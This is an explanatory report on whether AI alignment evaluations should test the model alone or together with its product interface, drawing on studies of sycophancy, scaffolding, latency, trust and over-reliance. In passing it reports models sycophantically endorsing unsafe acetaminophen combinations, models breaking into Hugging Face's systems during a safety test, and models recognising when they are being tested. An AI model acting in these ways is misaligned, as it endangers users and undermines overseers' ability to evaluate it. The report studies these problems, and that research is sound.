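# Whether alignment evaluations should test the model together with its product interface

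## Models, products and the cues a user sees

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users would want, for instance whether it keeps to sound advice when a user pushes back. In most of these tests, a researcher sends written prompts to a language model and scores its written answers, often using a second language model as judge. Most people use a model through an app, which may store facts about them, speak in a warm voice, pause before it replies or show three moving dots during the pause. Any of these could change how much people believe an answer and what they do with it. Some researchers therefore want evaluations to cover the whole product, while others would keep testing the model by itself, or study the model and its presentation separately.

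In this report, the *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The *product*, such as the ChatGPT app, is the model plus everything built around it that a user encounters. The *interface* is the part of the product through which the user sees, hears and addresses the model.

### One question, from the screen to the model and back

A person with a cold has taken a cold-and-flu remedy and now wants a painkiller too. Both products contain acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain), which damages the liver in overdose. The person asks a chatbot app whether it is all right to take both.

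Before the model receives that sentence, the app puts a system prompt in front of it, a block of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's web, desktop and mobile apps for its model Claude place one at the start of every conversation. Anthropic revises the text from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, through which outside programmers send requests to the model. Anthropic publishes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. A tester using the API therefore cannot reproduce the exact input the model receives from many app users.

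Stored memories may come next. ChatGPT can draw on details that a user has asked it to keep and on information from past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes the settings for both. A background process now reads through old conversations and writes up what seems useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares answers given with and without memory. When asked about flash equipment for underwater photography, ChatGPT gave a general shopping checklist without memory, but with memory it named a trigger to fit the user's own camera housing. A stored note that the person with the cold has liver disease could change the medical answer just as much.

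Part of the wait for a reply comes from the model's own processing. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports that, in one of its test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5 took a median of 0.9 seconds to produce its first word at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the highest. A busy server can lengthen the wait, and a designer can add a pause to make the system seem thoughtful. Meanwhile, the screen may show a typing indicator, which can operate independently of the model. According to WhatsApp's *Typing indicators*, a guide for businesses that answer customers on the service, the business's software turns the indicator on with a separate request, and it disappears when the reply arrives or after 25 seconds.

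The answer may appear word by word, which is called streaming, or all at once. A synthetic voice may read it aloud, and an avatar (an animated face or figure) may move its lips to match the words. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) observe that many companies seem reluctant to add faces, and guess that this is because visible eyes may make users less willing to confide.

### Surface cues and input components

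The parts a product adds to a model fall into two groups. A *surface cue*, such as typing dots or a pause the designer inserts, is an interface feature that changes what the user perceives but not what the model receives. An *input component*, such as the system prompt or memories, changes what the model receives and therefore what it may output. Developers call everything they place around the model *scaffolding*, which includes both groups as well as tools and document search.

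Surface cues can substantially change how people judge an answer, even when its text stays the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a question had come up before, the site randomly either streamed a fresh answer or showed a stored one from the same model almost instantly. For 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57% of decisive votes (those that were not ties) when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often. A test that scores only text would have given both versions the same score. Delay alone can also affect judgments. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), one model wrote all the answers, but participants' ratings of their quality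 varied with the wait. One proposed explanation for responses to human-like cues is the "computers as social actors" thesis, which holds that people apply social rules to machines even when they know they are machines.

The definition of a surface cue applies to one exchange at a time. A cue that doesn't change the first input can still change the second, because it can affect what the user writes next or whether they write at all. Chen and colleagues also found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points.

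Several features belong to both groups. Extra reasoning makes the user wait longer and may also change the answer. An answer that mentions the user's own camera shows the user that the product remembers, whether or not the answer is more accurate. Voice is the hardest case to classify because the word covers several different systems. ChatGPT's Read Aloud button, described in Tech.co's *How to Use ChatGPT’s New ‘Read Aloud’ Feature for AI Audio*, speaks an answer that is already on the screen, so it is purely a surface cue. Spoken conversation can affect the answer itself. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply and a third to speak it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that information could be lost between them. For example, if the first model mistranscribes the name of a medicine, the second answers a different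 question from the one the user asked.

OpenAI's later Advanced Voice Mode processed audio within a single model, so the sound of the user's speech became part of the input. GPT-Live, which the company released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to a text model in the background. Programmers can still choose any of the three designs, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents*. Choosing to talk could also change which model a user got. Until July 2026, Claude's voice mode ran only on Haiku, which Anthropic had picked for speed, according to the company's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), which announced the addition of the Opus and Sonnet models. A user who found Claude less careful in speech than in writing before then might have been reacting to the voice, the model, or both.

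### What a model-only test scores

A *model-only evaluation* scores a model's responses to fixed inputs, with no real user and no product interface. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. One topic in the test is the same problem the person with the cold faced, taking more than one product that contains acetaminophen.

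Each of its 600 cases consists of an unsafe belief, a safe position checked by a physician, and five prewritten user messages. The first message asks the question, the next three appeal in turn to the patient's own experience, to friends and family, and to articles or videos, and the fifth demands agreement outright. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word, and do not show it the safe position. A second model then reads each answer alongside the unsafe belief and the safe position, and labels the answer safe, unsafe or ambiguous. An answer that adds a warning but still helps the patient combine the two products counts as unsafe. On a sample of 100 conversations, the second model's labels and those of two human annotators agreed 92.5% of the time on average.

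Across 20 models, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of answers at the first message to 75.7% at the fifth. In one acetaminophen case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns, then gave an unsafe one when the scripted patient cited outside evidence. The test provided this useful information about the model without putting anyone at risk.

The test also left out a great deal. The scripted patient sends the same fifth message whatever the model has just replied, has no stored history, hears no voice and takes no medicine. A model-only test can still include some input components. Joy and Farhan ran every case under four different prompts, and adding an instruction against sycophancy to the plain prompt cut unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%. A product's real system prompt might do better or worse than theirs. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level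 Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry, that the model alone does not determine how a deployed system behaves. Even a test that included every input would not show whether a real person takes both medicines after reading the fifth answer.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Trust* is a user's attitude that the system will serve them well under uncertainty. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, for example, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) asked students and staff at a German university to rate their agreement with four statements, such as "I trust ChatGPT", from one to five.

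*Reliance* is what the user does with the output. In an experiment, researchers can count how often participants follow advice. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers 65% of the time on average. Records of real conversations give a weaker measure. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' replies to checkable claims and recommendations into accepting, checking and challenging, and found that 28.7% checked or challenged. The rest carried on, though some of those users may have looked the matter up elsewhere, which a transcript would not record.

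*Over-reliance* is following the system when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and that it does not rise and fall with trust, because people also follow advice to save time or effort. To measure it, a researcher has to know which answers are wrong and count how many of the wrong answers people accept. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that this count cannot distinguish someone who weighed the advice from someone who followed it blindly.

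A hypothetical example shows why reliance and over-reliance need separate counts. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and users follow 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Reliance, the share of all advice followed, is 70%, and over-reliance, the share of wrong advice followed, is 50%. Now suppose a new voice raises users' trust. If they then follow 76 right pieces of advice and still 10 wrong ones, reliance rises to 86%, over-reliance stays at 50%, and users are better off. If they instead follow 60 right pieces and 18 wrong ones, reliance rises only to 78%, but over-reliance rises to 90%. A trust questionnaire could give the same higher score in both cases.

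More trust is therefore not harmful in itself. It may be warranted, and too little trust can also do harm, as when a patient ignores a correct warning about acetaminophen. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves. The German study shows how hard calibration can be to judge. The university had put its own design and logo on a chatbot whose default model was GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among 116 people who used both, average trust was 3.60 out of 5 for the university's version and 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also worried less about privacy with the university's version, which was partly justified because the university kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU.

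Respondents also reported noticing fewer made-up facts in the university's version, but that impression may have been wrong. On 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. With so few questions, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the university's version did slightly better on a separate test of spotting false statements. The survey also cannot show that the logo caused the extra trust, because the two products differed in settings, access and on-screen warnings too. Despite the difference in trust, Hannig and colleagues found no reliable difference in how carefully people said they checked the answers.

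### Two readings of the question

In an alignment evaluation, testing the model together with its interface can mean two things. It can mean testing the model's behaviour inside the product. A tester would send the acetaminophen question through the real app, with its system prompt, a set of stored memories and perhaps recorded speech, and score the answer much as before. Or it can mean testing the product's effects on people, by measuring whether users believe the answer, check it, and take the second medicine.

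Evaluations of a system's responses and of its effects on users can share the same name. For GPT-Live, OpenAI tested the model on generated audio in several risk areas, including emotional reliance on AI, and separately announced longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance after release. The audio tests examine how the system responds in such conversations, but only the monitoring can show whether users are coming to depend on it.

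Input components matter whether an evaluation measures the model's output or its effect on users. Surface cues, such as typing dots, matter mostly when it measures the effect on users. A tester who wants to know what the model will output about acetaminophen can leave out the dots without changing the result, at least for a single exchange. In a study of whether people follow the advice, the dots might be the only difference between the two groups.

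## The case for testing the whole product

People who want evaluations to cover the whole product object to what others conclude from model-only test scores, though they rarely call the tests worthless. When a developer reports that a model gives truthful answers or resists flattery, readers take this as a fact about the app on their phones. Varad Vishwarupe and three colleagues at Oxford reject that inference in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They accept that a truthfulness test measures something real about a model, but deny that it shows how a system built around the model will behave with its users.

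### Two clinical assistants with one model

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system, B, as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is the scaffolding, and C is the context, which covers who the users are, what they are trying to do and who oversees the system. They don't specify f and use the formula only to claim that behaviour depends on all three inputs.

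One example is a system that helps clinicians make decisions. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, one version passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. Another version uses the same model but requires it to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

A tester who examines only the model will record the same score for both versions, say 90 out of 100, because both contain the same M. Any rule for predicting behavior from scores gives a single prediction for 90. The two versions behave differently, so that prediction is wrong for at least one of them. Adding test questions doesn't help, because both versions will score the same on those too. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it would produce exactly the same data, and B is unidentifiable from the model's results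 alone. The tester could avoid this problem by holding S and C fixed, or by showing that they make no difference, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that neither condition usually holds in real deployments.

The reasoning is valid, but it needs only one pair of deployments that behave differently. If scaffolding changed one answer in a million, M would still fail to identify B, but the difference would be too small to justify redesigning the tests. The example also makes the contrast as sharp as possible, since only one developer has ordered the model to ask questions. The argument therefore establishes that a model's score is insufficient, but only experiments can show how much it leaves out.

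### Four prompts and three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. They wrote 15 questions about medicine, law and technology. Twelve lacked details that a good answer would need, and three were complete, to check whether the models asked for clarification even when nothing was missing. Each model answered every question under four system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. One prompt was a plain baseline. The other three told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

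Two coders, who did not know which prompt lay behind a transcript, scored how far each answer helped the user to check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 incomplete questions:

| Model | Plain prompt | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

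The checking prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions but had no effect on GPT-4o's. Llama gave users the most help when it wasn't asked to, although with 12 answers per condition, its differences could be due to chance. This pattern is an interaction effect, meaning that the prompt's effect depends on the model. A tester therefore can't measure a prompt's effect on one model and add the same amount to every other model's score.

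The flat GPT-4o result is somewhat suspect. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the model "saturated", which is an odd description when its score is so near the bottom of the scale. They also print a sample conversation in which GPT-4o, under the same checking prompt, tells a patient on blood-pressure medicine how confident it is, what it has assumed and which blood test to get. They score that conversation 2. It is an illustration from outside the blinded test, and one good conversation is weak evidence about an average, but GPT-4o could evidently follow the instruction at least once.

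The Claude result counts against one of the paper's rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence into four levels: the trained model itself, its responses to fixed inputs, its behavior over a conversation, and the whole system operating under real policies and oversight. They hold that evidence from one level gives only an upper bound for claims about a higher one. But scaffolding can improve a model's results as well as worsen them. Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with a better one, so the plain-prompt score was not an upper bound.

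The experiment changed only the system prompt, which is an input component. It had no users and no visible interface, so it offers no direct evidence about surface cues such as a voice or a delay. A model-only test can include a system prompt, as Joy and Farhan's sycophancy test did. The experiment therefore supports testing the model with the prompts its product uses, which is a much smaller change than testing the whole product.

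### How far scaffolding moves a safety score

In a far larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured what model-only tests leave out. It tested six leading models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, and scored 60,112 answers. The models answered either directly or inside one of three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. In the multi-agent scaffold, several instances of the model work on the question. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question up, sends the pieces to separate "workers" and combines what they return.

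On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no change. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 questions. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

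Defenders of model-only testing can fairly cite the 0.5% figure. Even the map-reduce drop is partly due to the test format. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers treated it as an open question and the last step had to turn their replies back into a choice. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions, each with its own scoring method, could shift scores on identical items by about 5 to 20 points without any scaffold.

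However, the averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic, lowering its score by 16.8 points, and made Llama 4 much less so, raising its score by 18.8. Averaged over those two models, the scaffold appears to have almost no effect. The 15.1% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the four benchmarks measure different things and differ in difficulty. With no scaffold, only 33.8% of answers to the sycophancy questions were non-sycophantic, by far the lowest baseline of the four.

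Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The evidence supports this at least for sycophancy, since a buyer who chose between those two models on their direct scores could badly misjudge how they would behave inside map-reduce. But users don't see these scaffolds operate, and no user read the answers. Like the Oxford experiment, this one concerns the model's inputs and outputs.

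### What existing tests score

A developer could test every configuration and still miss what users need, if the tests score the wrong things. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore audited 16 well-known evaluations. Among them were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two models. Two trained coders from outside the team read the documentation and gave each evaluation 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions. These covered whether the evaluation scores a system for

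- clarifying vague requests
- letting users steer how it reaches an answer
- helping users check the answer
- keeping track of earlier turns
- building a shared understanding
- taking on its share of the work when a misunderstanding needs fixing
- adapting to the individual
- working within realistic rules and oversight.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.87. All 16 evaluations scored 0 for helping users check answers. On steering, τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools under set policies, scored 1 and the other 15 scored 0. TruthfulQA scored 0 on everything. τ-bench and a puzzle-solving test called Common Ground had the highest total, 8 out of a possible 16.

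If someone taking cold medicine asks whether they can add a painkiller, an answer they can check might explain that the danger is a double dose of acetaminophen and suggest comparing the active ingredients on the two boxes. A bare "no" would get the same score on a benchmark that measures only truthfulness.

Using real users' questions does not fix this by itself, because what a benchmark measures depends on how its makers score it. Arena-Hard uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, but it scored lower than Chatbot Arena on three of the eight dimensions because it discards the conversation around each prompt.

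Seven of the coders' eight disagreements ended with the lower score. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this conservative, but their paper is about what benchmarks lack, so lower scores favor its thesis. The effect was small. The coders disagreed about only one evaluation on the dimension of checking answers, a broad suite called HELM, whose explanation metrics one coder thought deserved a 1.

For testing interfaces, a bigger limitation is that none of the eight dimensions covers how an answer reaches the user. A benchmark could get full marks on all eight even if it included no spoken answers or pauses.

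Sixteen hand-picked evaluations are a small sample. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger one, with 791 measures of fairness, privacy, trust and other ethical qualities from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the user's interaction with that output (some measures count under more than one heading). The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. One measure, for example, is the share of a model's outputs that contain offensive language. It identifies a hazard but doesn't show whether anyone read those outputs or how readers experienced them.

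The database search behind that review ended in August 2023, too early to include most research on today's chatbots, and nearly half the measures concern fairness, for instance in loan approvals. Trust is an exception to the overall percentages, since 81 of the 84 trust measures cover the user's interaction with the system. Researchers therefore already know how to include people in a test of trust, but the benchmarks in the Oxford audit, which developers use to describe alignment, omit that interaction.

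### Harms that a single answer does not show

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) begins with the user instead of the system, imagining a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student's decisions slowly get worse and their emotional dependence grows. The paper calls this "a pattern of harm entirely missed by conventional evaluation methods".

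They trace the failure partly to static testing, by which they mean scoring fixed inputs and outputs in isolation. Whether a test is static doesn't depend on who does the scoring. A study in which a thousand people each judge a single reply is still static, while a test with simulated users can count as interactive if researchers check its results against real users. Static tests miss effects that accumulate slowly, as when small biases in many answers end up shaping how a manager hires. They also miss attachment, because warmth that is harmless in one reply may encourage dependence over weeks, and behaviour that appears only after several turns, such as a model starting to express human desires.

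Model-only tests can catch some of this. Using such tests, Joy and Farhan found that unsafe agreement rose over five scripted messages. A longer script may be enough to show what a model does late in a conversation, but it can't show how months of conversation affect the student.

Ibrahim and colleagues also object that most tests assume one "universal" user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety ratings depend on who the user is. They put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had professionals invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with a client's profile. Without a profile, it rated the answers 5, or safe. With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, it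 rated the same answers 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients with low vulnerability it rated them 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, a little strict for them.

People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, which might close the gap. To test this, the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either facts that users said they would probably mention or facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set closed the gap completely. The numbers come from a judging model that the researchers did not formally validate against human experts, and nobody acted on the advice, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The remedy also doesn't require a product interface, because a tester can give the judge a user profile, just as a tester could tell it that the person with the cold has liver disease.

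Ibrahim and colleagues' strongest objection is that a test can establish that a reply contains manipulative language without showing that the language changed anyone's decision. To find that out, researchers have to measure people's beliefs, choices, feelings or dependence. A better script or a better judge can't replace those measurements, because the harm in question is a change in a person.

Yet Ibrahim and colleagues concede that once experiments with people have shown which model behaviours cause which effects, testers can routinely check for those behaviours with cheap static tests of the model alone. This works only while the link between behaviour and effect stays the same. If a new voice made users respond more strongly to the same flattering sentence, the static test would still count flattering sentences correctly but would underestimate the harm.

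Whether voices do this is a separate empirical question. Ibrahim and colleagues draw their examples from text and don't list a missing interface among the faults they identify. A researcher could answer all their objections by studying a varied group of participants for several months using a plain text box.

### Safety outside the model

The best-known slogan on this side of the debate is *AI safety is not a model property*, the title of a 2024 newsletter essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They wrote that safety "depends to a large extent on the context and the environment". In their main example, phishing, a criminal asks a model for an email that warns an employee of an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. An honest manager might need the same email. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model can't refuse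 to write such emails for the criminal without also refusing the manager.

Testing the whole product would not solve this problem either. An email assistant with its real system prompt, memory and interface would write the same message, and the tester would find nothing wrong with it. The context Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind therefore extends well beyond the product, to defences such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

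Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also offers less support on over-reliance than its title suggests. It deals mainly with misuse and places over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope, adding that for such harms "studying models makes sense". They don't say that studying models is enough, but citing the essay in favour of testing voices and typing indicators goes beyond what it argues. Even within misuse they allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they say that aligning models is not useless. Despite the contrasting titles, they partly agree with a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose.

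Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs. They also consider giving the model the context it lacks, but object that judging a user's intentions would require extensive access to that person's private information. This would break the security principle that software should have no more access than its task requires, and it would give thieves something new to steal. Memory in chatbots involves the same trade-off. A stored note about liver disease could make advice about acetaminophen safer, but it is also a medical record that could leak.

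Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent work concerns capability rather than harm to users. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate the capability of deployed systems, because they favour tasks that a tester can specify precisely. Tests of sycophancy can also err in either direction if they leave out the product, since one scaffold made Claude more sycophantic and Llama less so.

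### From prompts to voices and typing dots

Vishwarupe and colleagues list the user interface as part of S, alongside prompts, memory, retrieval and tools, so their evidence about prompts can seem to apply to typing dots too. Whether the formula covers the dots depends on the meaning of B, which they don't define precisely. If B is only the text of a single exchange, a tester can leave the dots out of S. If B includes whether the person with the cold takes the second medicine, the dots may belong in S, and a test without users would fail to identify B even if it reproduced every input exactly.

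Ecological validity, an older idea from the social sciences, strengthens the case for including surface cues in the test. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) borrows the concept, which means the degree to which a laboratory result applies to real life. It depends on whether the setting and materials resemble what people would really encounter, and whether the measurement captures how they actually respond. Joy and Farhan's test, with its scripted patient and judging model, falls short on all three criteria, for understandable reasons.

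Liao and Xiao apply the point about materials mainly to test questions, which should cover what users ask, but it applies equally well to answers. A person using voice mode hears a particular voice, speaking at a particular speed after a particular pause, while a judge would score a transcript. The visitors to the French website that Chen and colleagues studied favoured texts that streamed, but they were only voting on which answer was better, with nothing at stake. We can't tell from their votes whether they would have followed worse advice because it streamed.

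Because realism takes money and time, Liao and Xiao would accept a cheap test as a stand-in for a realistic one if its makers say what it leaves out. Transformer's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* calls for more, including data from real users that would show which failures happen and how. Its writers have a stake in the answer because they launched a company to build evaluations of that kind.

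Companies already test their interfaces by showing different versions to different users and comparing what they do. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because clicks, response times, return visits and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, while users have goals of their own, such as being able to check an answer. A company could learn from such an experiment that a warmer voice brings people back more often without learning whether they also accept more of the product's wrong answers.

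## The case for testing the model by itself, or the two separately

Someone could accept the whole Oxford argument and still not want evaluators to test the interface. The argument shows that a model's score is not enough to predict how a product will behave, but evaluators have limited time and money, and testing products may be a poor use of them. One alternative is to evaluate only the model. Few people defend this outright, and the best arguments for it come from guides and essays written for other purposes. Another alternative is to have different people test the interface separately.

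### One test for many products

A company that sells access to a model through an API has little control over what its customers build. If one health app offers two system prompts, memory on or off, four voices and three reply speeds, there are 48 combinations to test. Some or all of the results go out of date whenever the app's makers rewrite a prompt or switch to a newer model. A model-only test needs repeating only when the model changes, however many apps use it.

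Outside testers already struggle to test the model by itself. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some of them now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls automated tests "a practical foundation for third-party evaluation work" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because they can handle large numbers of results and testers can apply them consistently to different models. This endorsement is limited, since the guide deals mainly with what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, such as sycophancy tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National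 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also recommends automated tests, especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they can't meet every objective.

Fixed inputs also let evaluators compare models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, writes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that benchmark results can be compared "at scale, over time, and across models and systems". Joy and Farhan tested 20 models on the same 600 cases, so a buyer can compare the results. If two companies each tested their own app, with different voices and different users, nobody could tell whether a difference in the results came from the models.

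Scores on a fixed test still vary by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measures this variation for SimpleAudit, a tool that scores a model's safety from 0 to 100. For models with their safeguards intact, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, and the paper concludes that ten runs are enough to compare models that differ by 5 to 20 points.

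The 0.9 understates how much the average would vary between fresh sets of runs, because the nine runs came from the same ten. Dropping one run out of ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.92. If the runs are normally distributed, the averages of two fresh sets of ten would differ by about four points on average. Ten runs are therefore enough to distinguish models 20 points apart, but not five.

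A score can also be repeatable and measure the wrong thing. *When No Benchmark Exists* leaves it to each team that deploys a model to establish that the score is meaningful for its own use. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the comparability argument directly, complaining that current practice "often privileges comparability over validity". The International Network warns of a related danger, that automation can push testers towards whatever a machine can easily score. A machine can label an answer about acetaminophen safe or unsafe more easily than it can find out whether the person with the cold understood it.

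To keep results somewhat comparable, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that every laboratory test its model inside the same few scaffolds, such as a standard prompt that tells the model to ask clarifying questions, and report the exact configuration. This seems worth doing, but the standard scaffolds would differ from real products, so someone would still have to show that the results apply to those products. Identical prompts are also not always fair. The International Network advises testers to score all answers the same way, but to let prompts vary between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

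### Dangers that need no user

A model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so with or without an avatar. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out an approach to testing the model itself. It calls for tests of a model's capabilities and its propensity to cause harm, and for using the results in decisions about training as well as release.

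METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals of its own during training or inside the company. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who use them, and their safety tests reflect that. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

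By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test that involved no user or product interface. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in remarks quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

For dangers of this kind, testing the finished product comes too late. But METR's argument is about when to test, and METR explicitly accepts that testing before release makes sense where most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. Over-reliance on medical advice is clearly a risk of mass adoption.

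The interface could also affect the results of tests for some extreme risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* includes manipulation among its examples, and manipulation works only on people. A voice or a face might make a manipulative model more effective, so testing only its text could understate the danger. Developers also already use human participants to study some dangerous knowledge. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls an uplift study, one group gets an advanced model and another gets only web search, and researchers compare how well each group completes steps towards, say, making a pathogen. The difference between the groups could depend partly on how easy the model is to use.

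Testing for a disposition to deceive raises a different problem, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. A bare, scripted prompt may be easy to recognise as a test, and a realistic system prompt and plausible memories could make it more convincing. This is a reason to include the parts of the product that supply the model's input, but not display features such as typing dots.

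### Faults fixed at the source

Flaws in a model reach the products built on it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that biases and security weaknesses "could quickly proliferate" unless someone catches them first. If a model tends to give in when a patient insists on combining two cold remedies, retraining it once could improve every app that uses it, including apps whose makers have never thought about sycophancy. Repairing each app separately would take far longer and miss some.

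The same paper also argues in reply that once other developers have their own copies of a model, nobody can make them install the corrected version. This matters most for models that anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for everyone, although its customers may object.

Even developers who start from the corrected model may undo the correction. In an experiment described in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), researchers took models trained to meet a fairness standard and trained them further for a new purpose, as a downstream developer might. The models could lose their original fairness, though with worse results on other goals. Fairness is only one property, and further training is a bigger change than adding a prompt. But Gringras's sycophancy results show that a scaffold can also substantially shift a model's behaviour without retraining.

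Some faults come from the interface, and retraining the model would not remove them. On the French government site, for example, the same text received fewer votes when it appeared instantly than when it streamed.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe safety is a property of models partly "because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". A company could check its model, release it and know when it was liable, and researchers could rely on the technical methods they already have. This convenience may well explain the belief's popularity, but it doesn't make the belief false. A convenient test is worth having if it also predicts something.

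### Dividing the work

The second alternative is to test the interface too, since it matters, but to have different specialists test it and the model. Alignment researchers know how to probe a model for deception, while human-computer interaction researchers know how to find out whether people notice a warning. Product teams can change the interface, and consumer regulators can act when a design misleads people.

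Google DeepMind researchers proposed a version of this division in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023). They distinguish a system's capabilities, its effects on the people who interact with it, and its effects on society. They give the system's developers primary responsibility for evaluating capabilities. They consider the companies that build applications "best placed to evaluate human interaction effects", since those companies know their users and hold the data, and they would often leave society-wide effects to governments and other outsiders. All three kinds of evaluation can happen at the same time.

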